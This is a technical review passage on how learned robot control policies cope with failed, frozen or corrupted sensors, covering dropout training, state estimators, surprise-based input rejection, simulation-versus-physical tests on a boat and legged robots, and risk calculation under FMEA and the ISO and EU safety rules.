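*LA-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about faults absent from training. LA-JEPA is a world-action model that runs on features from a pretrained video network. During training, the researchers randomly removed camera views, always keeping at least one, and removed proprioception 10% of the time. They tested the model on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark by Fei and colleagues in which cameras move, images become noisy and lighting changes, but no camera goes missing.

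The full training recipe gave a success rate of 79.5%. Success fell to 75.5% when camera removal was left out of training, and to 78.6% when proprioception removal was left out. Training with missing cameras therefore seems to help a little with cameras that work badly. Altering the training images helped more, since leaving that out reduced success by 13.0 points. Leaving out either kind of sensor removal had no significant effect on the standard LIBERO tasks.

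The effect was much larger in an earlier comparison. When the group sometimes removed either camera during training, instead of only the wrist camera, success rose from 11.4% to 43.8% with shifted viewpoints and from 42.0% to 67.1% with noisy images. Training without the scene camera may help a policy use the wrist camera when the scene view is misleading. But the change also nearly doubled the average number of missing views per training example, from 0.10 to 0.19, so part of the gain may come from removing views more often rather than from including the scene camera.

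These results come from single training runs and depend on other choices in the training recipe. On RoboTwin, a simulation of two-armed robots, removing wrist-camera views during training raised success in altered scenes by 7.1 points in an early version of the recipe. In the final version, success was 2.8 points higher without camera removal, but a difference that small could be variation between training runs. Clémente and colleagues also found that the LIBERO-Plus software had added stray text to the instructions in 8,493 of its 10,030 test cases. The 79.5% and 75.5% figures come from this uncorrected version, so most of those tests combined a changed scene or image with a garbled instruction.

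Suh and colleagues found that training a policy on black frames only partly protected it against frozen frames.

### Carrying an estimate across a gap

Dropout training teaches a policy to use what is left. A memory can also preserve what the missing sensor measured before it failed. The basic method alternates between predicting and correcting. Let x̂(t) be the estimated position of an object, u(t) its predicted movement since the previous step, and y(t) the sensor's reading. Then

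x̂(t) = x̂(t − 1) + u(t) + K · [y(t) − x̂(t − 1) − u(t)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the reading and the prediction. K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the reading corrects the estimate. When no reading arrives, K is 0 and the estimate equals the prediction.

Suppose an arm pushes a box at 2 centimetres per second and something blocks the camera for three seconds. A policy that keeps using the last image will have the box's position wrong by 6 centimetres at the end. A policy that tracks the box by predicting its speed to within 5% will be wrong by at most 3 millimetres. Without new images to correct it, that error could reach 1 centimetre after ten seconds. The first image after the camera's view returns removes most of the error.

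A policy's own network can learn a similar calculation. Designers often use a long short-term memory (LSTM) for this, a network that updates a set of stored numbers at every time step. They can train this memory as part of the policy or train it separately to estimate a specific quantity.

### Pushing a box that the camera can't see

*Learning Visuotactile Estimation and Control for Non-prehensile Manipulation under Occlusions* (Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar, 2024) compared both approaches. A simulated robot had 20 seconds to push a box to within 1 centimetre and 15 degrees of a target. The camera saw the box for about two seconds on average before losing it for about ten, so the box was hidden for most of a long episode. While the box was hidden, the observation repeated its last visible position and included a flag that it was hidden. The robot could still measure its hand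 position and the contact force.

The group trained an estimator on 750,000 simulated attempts to predict the box's position and angle, along with its own uncertainty. The attempts came from 300 versions of a policy saved at different stages of its training, from random movement to skilled pushing. At run time, the estimator makes 50 predictions, with different neurons switched off each time, and averages them. The spread of these predictions is part of the uncertainty estimate.

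The camera alone, including its outdated readings, gave an average position error of 49.8 millimetres. The estimator reduced this to 4.4 millimetres. The next table shows how often different policies succeeded under the kind of occlusion used in training.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained with the estimator, receives its uncertainty | 94% |
| Trained with the estimator, no uncertainty input | 92% |
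| Trained without occlusions, estimator added afterwards | 83% |
| Trained with a simpler estimator | 64% |
| Trained by imitation, no separate estimator | 38% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, no separate estimator | 12% |

The simpler estimator had an average error of 7.6 millimetres, only about 3 millimetres worse, but the target allowed just 1 centimetre. The imitation policy also had an LSTM, so memory alone was not enough. Training an estimator directly on the box's true position helped much more.

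The group then compared episodes without occlusion to episodes in which the view was lost and never returned. Performance fell by 6.7% for the policy that received the uncertainty and by 8.3% for the one that used the estimator without the uncertainty. Without an estimator, performance fell by 45.8% for reinforcement learning and 37.6% for imitation. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues do not state whether these are percentage points or relative losses. The two policies without an estimator also performed poorly under the training occlusions, so they are not strong baselines.

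When pushing the box, the policy also switched sides more often, averaging 4.2 times per episode compared with 2.7 for a policy that could always see the box. Touching another side provides new information about where the box is, and the estimator's uncertainty fell sharply after these switches. The policy learns to do this only if it trains with the estimator, which may explain part of the gain from 83% to 94%.

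On a physical arm with a camera mounted above the pusher, the system succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with naturally occurring occlusions, all ten with five-second occlusions caused by a person, and seven of ten in which the view never returned. All the tests used one box shape and the same kind of fault as in training, with working force readings and a correct flag. They don't show how the estimator would perform with a frozen image that wasn't flagged or a drifting force sensor.

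### When the whole observation disappears

Memory helps less when the robot loses all its readings at once. Noronha and Liang tested their MEMBOT policies by replacing the entire observation, including proprioception, with zeros at random time steps. The table compares a policy that has no memory with one that uses a simple state-space model, which updates a list of stored numbers and was their best-performing memory on the first two tasks.

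| Task | Policy | All readings arrive | 75% arrive | 50% arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide a plate | With memory | 95.0% | 41.0% | 9.0% |
| Slide a plate | Without memory | 46.2% | 18.2% | 1.0% |
| Press a handle | With memory | 82.0% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Press a handle | Without memory | 39.3% | 17.2% | 1.0% |
| Close a drawer | With memory | 54.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| Close a drawer | Without memory | 63.5% | 47.5% | 37.3% |

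The paper claims that MEMBOT maintains 65 to 80% of its peak performance when half the observations are missing. The results support this claim only for the drawer task. On the plate and handle tasks, the policy with memory kept less than a tenth of its original success. It did better than the memoryless policy at every level of missing readings, but much of that advantage was already present when no readings were missing. When 75% of readings arrived, both policies kept about 40% of their original success at sliding the plate. Memory helped more clearly on the handle task, where the policy with memory kept 66% and the memoryless policy kept 44%.

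When half the readings arrive at random, a gap lasts only two steps on average. The box-pushing policy kept working through gaps of about 150 steps, but it always received the hand's position, the contact force and a flag for the missing reading. It was also trained on far more data than Noronha and Liang used. They collected 60 demonstrations per task, then ran 100,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They describe varying the number of missing readings in training, but also list training at different levels as future work, so it is unclear how closely the test matched the training.

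Estimating a missing sensor's readings can also cause a robot to fail. Peri and colleagues gave an ordinary Cassie policy a second network that filled in a missing sensor from the previous ten time steps. In simulation, its predictions were accurate for the first 5 to 10 steps but deteriorated after 15 to 20. The robot struggled to balance and fell after about 250 steps. The group suspects a feedback loop in which a small error leads to an unusual movement, which puts the robot in a situation the second network has rarely encountered and makes the next prediction worse. On Walker, extending the history to 50 steps made no significant difference. Training the policy and the second network together helped, but the RME, which doesn't try to reconstruct missing readings, still performed better.

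### Rejecting readings that don't fit the prediction

The RME and the box-pushing policy both rely on a signal that a sensor has failed. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) had their system find the faulty inputs without that signal.

Their policies use a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's situation will develop. Before a new observation arrives, the model assigns a probability p(z) to each possible internal description z of the situation. After the observation, it assigns a revised probability q(z). The surprise is

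Σ q(z) · log(q(z) / p(z)), summed over all descriptions.

If a car's model gives a 90% probability that the road is clear and a new image doesn't change that, the surprise is zero. If the image lowers the probability to 10%, the surprise is about 1.76. In the group's simulations, surprise rose steadily as they added more noise to the sensors.

When surprise is abnormally high, the system searches for a subset of sensors that produces less of it and ignores the others. Checking every subset would take too long with many sensors, so the group developed a faster search that usually performed about as well. The policy also needs to be trained with sensor dropout, because otherwise a missing input would itself be surprising.

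The group tested this on simulated driving and navigation tasks, corrupting the inputs with faults such as random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delayed frames. In the driving tests, up to five inputs failed at once. As more inputs failed, ordinary policies often scored near or below zero. Policies with dropout training alone did better, but glare and delays still disrupted them because they had no way to decide which input to ignore. Policies that also used the surprise test scored highest overall, and their scores declined only mildly as more sensors failed. The dropout training removed inputs but did not add glare or delay, so these results are stronger evidence of protection against untrained faults than the tests with matching masks.

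However, at least one input always stayed intact, and several of the driving inputs were overlapping bird's-eye maps drawn by the simulator. A real car would have to build these maps from its cameras and other sensors, so one dirty lens could corrupt several maps at once. Delayed frames also remained difficult for every method, and performance fell as the delay grew. An old image can look normal and differ only slightly from the prediction, which makes it harder to reject than an image with glare.

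A robot with a single camera has no other input to switch to. Zollicoffer and colleagues had the policy ignore an image when the world model's reconstruction of it had an error more than five standard deviations above normal. The policy then acted on the world model's predictions until an acceptable image arrived. In a simulated four-lane driving task, this method performed better than both the unmodified policy and a filter that smoothed the images. Corrupting a larger share of frames generally did more damage than corrupting each frame more strongly, which is consistent with the model's predictions drifting when no images correct them. The group suggests using the time gained for a cautious response such as pulling over, much as some legged robots switch to a fallback policy.

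Surprise measures whether a reading is unexpected, but a correct reading can be unexpected too. If a child runs into the road and only one camera sees the child, that camera may produce the most surprise, and the search for a less surprising subset could exclude it. A stricter threshold for excluding sensors would reduce such mistakes but let more faulty readings through. To measure these mistakes, a tester would have to stage rare events with every sensor working and count how often the system discards a reading that shows the event.

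## Do results from simulation hold on a physical robot?

Simulation can predict which faults a physical robot will find hardest, but it predicts less reliably how much performance the robot will lose, and it misses failures whose causes nobody programmed into the simulator. The closest comparison tested a small boat under the same 14 conditions in a simulator and on the water. Tests on legged robots add physical faults such as covered and dazzled cameras. Those robots mostly kept walking where they could feel their way, but one failed every time it needed to see an obstacle in advance and couldn't.

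### Three ways to test a fault

A tester can simulate both the fault and the robot, use software to inject the fault on a physical robot, or cause the fault physically, for instance by covering the camera lens.

| Test | What is real | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated fault, simulated robot | Nothing | Delays, motor limits and camera behaviour that nobody modelled |
| Software fault, physical robot | Body, motors and timing | Automatic exposure and the driver's response to the fault |
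| Physical cause, physical robot | The sensor and its driver as well | Wear, and faults that affect several sensors together |

A tester can simulate a hand covering the camera by replacing each image with a black frame, but a real colour camera with automatic exposure would respond to the darkness by becoming more sensitive. The policy might then receive a grey, noisy image, followed by an overexposed one when the hand moves away. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point, has no natural equivalent of black. *PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a blocked depth camera by setting every pixel to either the nearest or the farthest distance. *CAP* (2026) uses those two values and random ones in its simulations.

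The driver, the software that passes images from the camera to the robot's computer, can also change how a fault affects the policy's input. The robot in *CAP* acts on the latest depth image available. If the camera stopped sending images, the policy would presumably keep using the last one, so a broken cable would freeze the image rather than black it out, unless other software checked the image's age.

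Physical tests include these effects but are harder to repeat, because an operator can't wave a mirror in front of a camera exactly the same way twice. They also miss faults the tester doesn't stage. Tape on a clean lens doesn't reproduce months of scratches, and covering one camera doesn't reproduce a weak power supply that disturbs several sensors at once.

### The same boat in simulation and on the water

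*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) tested a 1.35-metre boat that collects floating bottles. Its policy controls two thrusters using the boat's speeds, the policy's own previous commands, and the distance and direction of a target. A trial succeeds if the boat's centre passes within 15 centimetres of the target on the first approach. The researchers trained the policy in one simulator, then tested it in a second simulator with independent physics and on the water. In both settings, they ran the same 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, for 210 trials per setting.

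The boat's camera system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn an image into a target position, and it spends most of that time removing glare. At its usual speed of half a metre per second, the boat moves 12 centimetres in that time, which is nearly the whole margin for success. The software therefore records when the camera took each image and corrects for the boat's movement since then, assuming that the bottle has stayed still.

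In the matched trials, the group bypassed the camera. They calculated where each target would appear in an image, shifted that point by up to 5, 25 or 50 pixels, and gave the policy the resulting position. They also weakened the right thruster in software by scaling down its commands, but for the payload tests on the water they attached a 5.2-kilogram weight to one side of the boat. The table shows seven of the 14 conditions. Energy is the sum of the thruster commands per metre of straight-line distance to the target.

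| Condition | Successes, simulation | Successes, water | Energy, simulation | Energy, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 32.5 | 32.9 |
| Target shifted by up to 50 pixels | 15 | 15 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| Right thruster 50% weaker | 15 | 14 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| Weight 10 cm off centre | 15 | 15 | 35.6 | 41.0 |
| 30% thruster loss, weight 20 cm off centre and 50-pixel shifts | 15 | 15 | 57.1 | 54.9 |
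| Thruster delay missing from training | 14 | 11 | 58.5 | 64.4 |
| Thruster delay missing from training, position 100 ms late | 10 | 9 | 60.4 | 64.0 |

Success rates are a weak test of how well the two settings agree, because the boat reached all 15 targets in 12 of the 14 conditions in simulation and 11 of the 14 on the water. Energy use varies more, and ranking the conditions by it gives nearly the same order in both settings, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean identical orders).

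Simulation also predicted the size of the energy increase well when software caused the fault in both settings. Halving the right thruster's commands raised energy use by 60% in simulation and 61% on the water. The prediction was much less accurate for the physical weight. Placing it 10 centimetres off centre raised energy use by 9% in simulation but 25% on the water. To simulate the weight, the group had to choose values for the boat's new mass, balance and drag. They attribute the gap to effects the simulator didn't capture.

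The 50-pixel shifts were harmless in both settings, although they were about five times as large as the detector's errors in the field. The same pixel error corresponds to a much smaller distance when the target is close, so the boat locates the target more accurately as it approaches. In the field data, typical errors in detection and camera angle produced a position error of about a metre for a target 6 metres away, but less than 10 centimetres for a target within 2 metres. The shifts did increase unnecessary turning, from 0.21 to 0.50 radians in simulation and from 0.18 to 0.36 on the water, so the simulator overstated this effect.

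The worst failures came from the motors. A computer on the boat limits how fast the thruster commands can change, so going from full reverse to full forward takes up to two seconds. A policy trained without this limit swung from side to side in both settings. The test simulator could reproduce the problem only because Batista and colleagues had noticed a mismatch in early experiments, measured the limit and added it to the simulator. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a four-legged robot. The robot's stated maximum joint torque is 45 newton-metres, but their policies for fast, demanding movements transferred much better when the simulator allowed only 30.

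A position signal that arrived 100 milliseconds late caused no failures when the policy had trained with the thruster limit. Without that training, the same delay reduced successes from 14 to 10 out of 15 trials in simulation, and from 11 to 9 out of 15 on the water. With so few trials, these drops could be chance, but they suggest that testing a sensor fault with an accurate motor model could understate the damage on a robot whose motors respond differently.

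Batista and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as the average absolute difference over matched experiments. But in their results, each gap equals the difference between the simulated average and the field average for that condition. Differences in opposite directions therefore cancel, so a gap near zero doesn't show that individual trials matched.

The group then let the boat use its real camera and put 40 bottles in the water over five runs. The boat collected 35 without help, and an operator steered it to the other five, which had drifted out of the search area. The boat had reached all 20 targets in four similar runs with the camera bypassed. The detector also missed some bottles that were far away or hidden by sun glare. The noise test couldn't reveal either problem, because it only changed the reported position of a target that stayed still and never disappeared.

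### How three controllers handle a bad view

A legged robot whose camera fails can still sense the ground through its joints and its body's motion. This is enough on stairs and slopes, where the robot can react after each step, but not at a wide gap, which it has to see before it reaches the edge. *PROOF*, *CAP* and VB-Com use this sensing as a backup in different ways.

*PROOF* uses a gate that shuts out the camera. Its developers first train a teacher policy in simulation, which receives an exact map of the terrain. On ordinary terrain, the training hides the map from the teacher in about 40% of cases, so it also learns to walk by feel. A student policy with a depth camera then learns to imitate the teacher. It converts the camera images into a short numerical description of the terrain, and for each number it also predicts ℓ, the logarithm of its expected squared error. Training minimises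 the average of

e² · exp(−ℓ) + ℓ,

where e is the actual error. For a given error, this is lowest when ℓ = log(e²), so the network learns to predict how wrong its description is likely to be.

The gate is a small network that computes a score between 0 and 1 from these predictions, the terrain description and proprioception. When the score falls below 0.5, the gate closes and replaces the terrain description with zeros, as in the teacher's training without a map. It reopens only when the score reaches 0.8, which stops it from switching rapidly between open and closed. The network itself signals that a sensor has failed, whereas the experimenters supplied that signal to Peri and colleagues' policies.

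*CAP* instead trains a world model to reconstruct clean depth images from corrupted ones. The policy always receives both the model's internal state, which carries information from earlier images, and a separate summary of recent proprioception, with no switch between them. To keep the policy from depending too much on the world model, training sometimes replaces the model's output with zeros, adds noise to it, or swaps in the output from another simulated robot.

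A world model's memory can become misleading. In one demonstration, a robot with a covered camera climbed four stairs, stepped onto flat ground, and then took one more high step, as if the stairs continued. A version trained without the replacements took two extra high steps.

In *VB-Com*, Ren, Huang and colleagues (2025) train two complete policies for humanoid robots, one that uses a map of the terrain and one that walks blind. Two more networks estimate each policy's future return using only recent proprioception. The robot normally follows the map-based policy. If the map misses a gap and the robot steps into it, both estimates fall. The robot is then meant to follow whichever policy has the higher estimate, but the estimates aren't accurate enough at such moments to rank the policies reliably, so Ren and colleagues added a threshold that can also trigger the blind policy.

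VB-Com's switch can respond to a map that looks normal but is wrong, such as one that shows soft ground as solid, but the estimates fall only once the robot is already in trouble. *PROOF* can react before a bad image affects a step, provided the gate detects the problem. *CAP* can use the undamaged parts of an image that a switch would discard, but it has no explicit way to reject a convincing error.

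### Covered, dazzled and blurred cameras

In simulation with severely corrupted images, *PROOF* crossed each of five kinds of ordinary terrain in 95 to 100% of 100 episodes. A version whose teacher had always received the map never succeeded. A version that kept the teacher's training without a map but had no error prediction or gate succeeded in 73 to 96% of episodes. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning to walk without the camera, while the error prediction and gate added 4 to 22 percentage points.

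Wang and colleagues then tested six kinds of visual corruption on a physical Go2, a four-legged robot. For three of them, an operator covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it or waved a mirror in front of it. Software produced the other three, which were blur, blank images and random noise. They tested each kind on flat ground and on stairs, at commanded speeds of 0, 0.5 and 1 metre per second, with five trials per combination.

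The robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials, although in a third of them its only task was to stand still. All seven failures happened while it was moving on stairs. Five came from blur, one from the flashlight and one from the mirror. The paper's discussion mentions only the blur failures. Covering the camera, blanking the image and adding noise caused no failures in 90 trials, but these disruptions closely resemble the corruptions used in training.

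The blur was the most damaging corruption. On stairs, the robot succeeded in three of five trials at 0.5 metres per second and two of five at 1 metre per second. The software produced the blur by blending each depth image with earlier ones, so the images were also partly out of date. A blended image of stairs still looks like stairs, so the gate may find the blur harder to detect than a covered lens. In simulation, the gate missed 3% of corrupted time steps when the type of corruption had been used in training, but 24% when it was new (stripes and elliptical patches). Recording the gate's score during the physical trials would show whether it also missed the blur.

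*CAP* ran on a physical G1, a humanoid robot. The table gives the number of successes in five trials.

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fully covered | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the camera fully covered, the robot climbed stairs every time but failed all 15 trials on the other terrain. No remaining sensor could detect the edge of a platform or gap, so many of these failures may be unavoidable. In a separate run over mixed terrain, the robot climbed the stairs with the camera covered, then crossed the gap after an operator uncovered the camera. The timing of the fault therefore matters on the physical robot too, because losing the camera on the stairs is harmless if the view returns before the gap.

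The humanoid also walked with a flash shining into its camera, and outdoors among plants that disturbed the depth image in ways the simulator didn't include. *CAP* reports no success rates for these demonstrations, so they show that the robot can cope with such disturbances but not how often it does.

### Losing one of two cameras

The effect of losing a single camera can also depend on the obstacle ahead. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) built a controller for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot with two front depth cameras. A network converts the depth data into a local map that gives the height of each square of ground and the uncertainty of that height. The software combines these maps as the robot moves, and the policy uses the combined map to decide where to step.

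The uncertainty values help prevent the robot from treating a guess as an observation. Suppose the network guesses the height of a hidden patch of ground 100 times, with an error of 10 centimetres each time. If the errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to 1 centimetre. But repeated guesses about the same hidden patch tend to share the same error. The software therefore keeps either the old value or the new one, usually whichever is more certain, instead of averaging them.

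In simulation, the group disabled the upper front camera without retraining the policy. The robot still did well on most terrain but struggled with high obstacles, where it needs that camera's viewpoint to plan a climb. Deleting depth points or replacing them with random ones didn't reduce success, even at levels beyond those used in training. The group suggests that missing points make the map more uncertain and the robot more cautious.

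Zhang, Klemm and colleagues also ran the controller on a physical ANYmal-D and a two-legged robot, with the same mapping software as in simulation. But they disabled the camera only in simulation, so the physical runs don't show whether the robot would cope with losing it. While building the physical system, they found that the robot's position estimate was accurate but its speed estimate was noisy and delayed. A position error of 1 centimetre over a 20-millisecond step becomes a speed error of half a metre per second. They removed speed from the policy's inputs.

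### Which simulated results have a physical counterpart?

The boat study compares different faults on one policy, so it can't show whether simulation ranks different policies correctly. With corrupted images, *PROOF* and *CAP* both outperformed other methods in simulation, but each paper reports physical results only for its own method. Wang and colleagues did compare methods on the physical robot, but only with a clear view.

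The simulated rankings also depend on how the competing methods were trained. *CAP* compares its controller with one that switches to a blind mode when the image looks unreliable. With heavily corrupted images, the switching controller, which had trained with only mild noise, succeeded in 20.1% of episodes on average and CAP in 97.9%. A version trained on the same corruptions as CAP succeeded in 86.3%, compared with 97.6% for CAP on a slightly different set of terrain and corruption levels. That version used its blind mode less than 1% of the time. Most of the original difference therefore seems to come from training on corrupted images rather than from CAP's lack of a switch.

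The physical results are compatible with the size of the loss in simulation but too few to test it closely. CAP's success rate was 97.9% in simulation, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 physical trials with a partly covered camera (95% interval 76 to 99%). On stairs with the camera fully covered, it succeeded in 93.8% of simulated episodes and all five physical trials (95% interval 57 to 100%). Either physical result would also fit a true success rate well below the simulated one. The physical covers also may not match the simulated corruption in severity. The paper did not simulate a full cover on platforms or gaps, so the robot's 15 failures there cannot be compared with simulation.

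A physical robot can also fail differently from its simulated counterpart. When the camera froze, the simulated arm tested by Suh and colleagues consistently moved towards its joint limits, but the physical arm didn't do so consistently. On the boat, the physical system had additional failures because real bottles drifted away. In *LIBERO-VPro*, however, both the simulated and the physical arm usually failed when another object replaced the target.

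To predict physical success from simulation, a tester needs success rates for the same faults in both settings, and those rates must vary enough to reveal a relationship. The boat study tested two sensor faults in both settings: shifted target positions and a delayed position estimate. When the policy had trained with the correct thruster model, the boat succeeded in every trial with either fault, so a tester can't use these results to estimate how much a 20-point drop in simulated success would reduce success on the water. Faults strong enough to cause some failures in both settings would provide that information.

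## What do the results show about readiness for deployment?

A fault test shows what happens if a sensor fails. An operator deciding whether to deploy a robot also needs to know how often the sensor will fail, whether anything will detect the failure in time, and whether the response will prevent harm. A fault that looks worse in the test can be the smaller risk if it is rarer or easier to detect and handle.

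### From a test result to a risk

Suppose a warehouse robot can suffer two sensor faults. Fault A occurs once in 500 hours of operation and, without intervention, causes harm in 30% of cases. Fault B occurs once in 50 hours and, without intervention, causes harm in 2% of cases. The robot has a monitor that detects A 90% of the time and orders a stop, which works 95% of the time, but nothing detects B. A tester who knew only the harm rates would fix A first, without accounting for how often each fault occurs or whether the robot can detect it.

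Let λ be the number of faults per hour, h the chance of harm if nothing intervenes, d the chance that the monitor detects the fault, and s the chance that the stop then works. The expected number of harms per hour is

λ · h · (1 − d · s).

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per hour (λ) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Chance of harm if nothing intervenes (h) | 30% | 2% |
| Share of faults that end in a working stop (d · s) | 85.5% | 0% |
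| Harms per hour | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Average hours between harms | about 11,500 | 2,500 |

Fault B therefore causes harm more than four times as often as fault A when the monitor is running. Without the monitor, A would cause 6 × 10⁻⁴ harms per hour, more than B. The two faults would cause harm equally often if the monitor detected about 35% of A's occurrences.

The tester has to record harm directly because h can't be calculated from a success rate. Faults with similar failure rates can differ greatly in harm, as Suh and colleagues found when the wrist camera's image went black or froze. The formula also gives a bruise and a broken bone the same weight, so each level of severity needs its own calculation.

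The other inputs are often less certain than the test result. If a fleet has run for 5,000 hours without a particular fault, the fault could still occur as often as three times in 5,000 hours. Maintenance logs contain only the faults that somebody noticed, so they are least reliable for silent faults like B. Detection rates also tend to come from small samples. A monitor that caught 18 of 20 staged faults has an observed rate of 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%. Across that interval, the risk from A ranges from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ harms per hour, even if the other inputs are exact.

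The formula also assumes that faults the monitor misses are no more dangerous than those it detects. Suppose that, without intervention, 60% of missed faults and about 27% of detected ones would cause harm. The average is still 30%, but the risk from A rises to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. This is plausible because an image that looks normal but is wrong can cause the monitor and the policy to fail together.

### Listing the faults

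Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to find the faults that belong in this calculation. Engineers go through the robot part by part and list how each part can fail, what could cause the failure, how it would affect the robot, and how someone would detect it. For the arm that shelves mugs, a few lines might look like this.

| Fault | Possible cause | Effect on the arm | Possible check |
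|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera goes black | Loose connector | Misses or drops the mug | Image brightness |
| Scene camera freezes | Interrupted data link | Heads for an outdated position | Age of the latest image |
| Shoulder encoder reads 3 degrees too high | Bad calibration after a repair | Hand is about 4 cm off at a reach of 80 cm | Comparison with the cameras |
| Scene camera's lens gets dirty | Dust over several months | Errors grow slowly | Comparison with a stored reference image |

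An engineer can often work out how a fault will affect a conventional controller from the control equations, but has to run tests to find out how it will affect a trained network. Testers can in turn use the analysis to choose which faults to inject, including some, such as a poor calibration after a repair, that a list of image corruptions would leave out.

Many versions of FMEA rate each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings into a risk priority number. A fault that might kill someone (10 × 2 × 3 = 60) can therefore get the same number as one that might only damage goods (3 × 4 × 5 = 60). The 2019 handbook of the US and German car-industry associations AIAG and VDA replaced this number with a table of priorities that gives the most weight to severity.

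FMEA usually considers one fault at a time, so it can miss combinations of faults, as can tests that remove one sensor at a time. With fault trees, engineers start from a harmful event, such as the arm hitting a person, and work backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A fault tree can show that the monitor and the policy depend on the same camera, in which case multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the risk.

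### Detecting a fault in time

Some sensor faults are easy to detect while the robot runs. If the camera itself puts a time stamp on each image, the stamps reveal a broken data link. Exact repetition is another sign that the images have frozen, because electronic noise means that two successive images from a working camera are almost never identical. A biased encoder is harder to detect, because each reading is plausible by itself and the error shows only when the readings are compared with another sensor's. Dirt that builds up gradually may never cause a sudden change that a monitor could flag.

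A monitor's detection rate also depends on which faults the tester introduces. A learned monitor, such as the gate in *PROOF*, more often misses corruptions that its training didn't include, so an estimate of d from familiar faults is likely to be too high for unfamiliar ones.

Detecting a fault is useful only if there is still time to act. A frozen camera misleads the arm gradually, so a monitor has some time to detect it. At 20 images per second, a monitor that waited for five identical images would take a quarter of a second, leaving time for the arm to slow down. Waiting for 40 images would take two seconds, and by then the arm could already be pushing against something. The detection rate would be the same in both cases, so the tester should count a late detection as a miss.

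A more sensitive monitor detects faults earlier but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours. Fault A occurs 0.2 times per 100 hours, and the monitor detects 0.18 of them, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the monitor off. If they do, the detection rate measured in the test no longer applies to the robot in use.

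### When stopping is dangerous

The calculation for fault A treats a successful stop as harmless. That is often reasonable for an arm on a fixed base, because its brakes can hold it in place. Even then, a gripper that opens when it loses power drops the mug, and an arm that locks in position can trap a person against a table.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors. A category 1 stop halts the machine under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on.

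A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power to them, makes it fall. A 60-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 500 joules in a fall, roughly as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres. A category 2 stop keeps the motors on, but the robot needs working sensors to balance, even when standing still. If the fault has affected the inertial sensor, the robot may be unable to hold its position or kneel safely.

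The calculation should include the risk of stopping the robot. Fault B causes harm in 2% of cases when the robot continues. Suppose the designers add a perfect detector for B, but the robot falls whenever it stops, and 5% of the falls injure someone. The risk then rises from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ harms per hour, because stopping is more dangerous than continuing. False alarms also add risk. If there is one false alarm per 100 hours and each stop has a 1% chance of causing harm, false alarms cause 10⁻⁴ harms per hour, more than the remaining risk from fault A.

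A balancing robot therefore needs different responses to a sensor fault in different situations. The humanoid in *CAP* climbed stairs with its camera covered but failed at gaps. On stairs, continuing slowly to the next landing might be safer than stopping halfway up, but a robot approaching a gap should stop before the edge. The fallback behaviour has to work with the faulty sensor, so it needs its own fault test. A hardware trial that ends when the operator catches the robot with a safety rope measures the fault's effect but doesn't test whether the robot can stop safely on its own.

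### What standards and law require

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, focuses on safety functions, such as stopping the robot or limiting its speed, and requires each to be reliable enough for the risk it controls. It sets no minimum for how well the robot must do its job with a faulty sensor. An arm that stopped safely whenever a camera failed would have a poor fault-tolerance score, but it might be easier to approve than one that kept working at 90% of its usual success rate.

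ISO 13849 defines five performance levels, from a to e, for the reliability of those safety functions. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures is between one in a million and one in ten million per hour. The standard also grades diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that a system's own checks detect. Coverage from 90% up to 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high. In a category 3 design, a single fault must not disable the safety function.

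These figures can't simply be applied to a learned monitor. If a monitor misses one dirty lens in ten, the cause is inadequate training rather than a hardware failure, so its 90% detection rate in a test is not the same quantity as 90% diagnostic coverage. For this reason, engineers often put the safety function outside the learned policy, for example in a separate controller that limits the arm's speed whatever the policy commands.

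ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing is broken, including those caused by limits in the system's perception. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or heavy rain, that could lead to dangerous behaviour. They then have to reduce the risk from known scenarios and argue that the risk from undiscovered ones is low enough. A fault test with a fixed list of corruptions addresses only the known scenarios.

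The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, turns some of these aims into law. Under the regulation, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. An outside body must also assess machinery in which a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. This requirement could apply to a learned system that decides when to stop for a person, but would not apply to a policy that only moves mugs.

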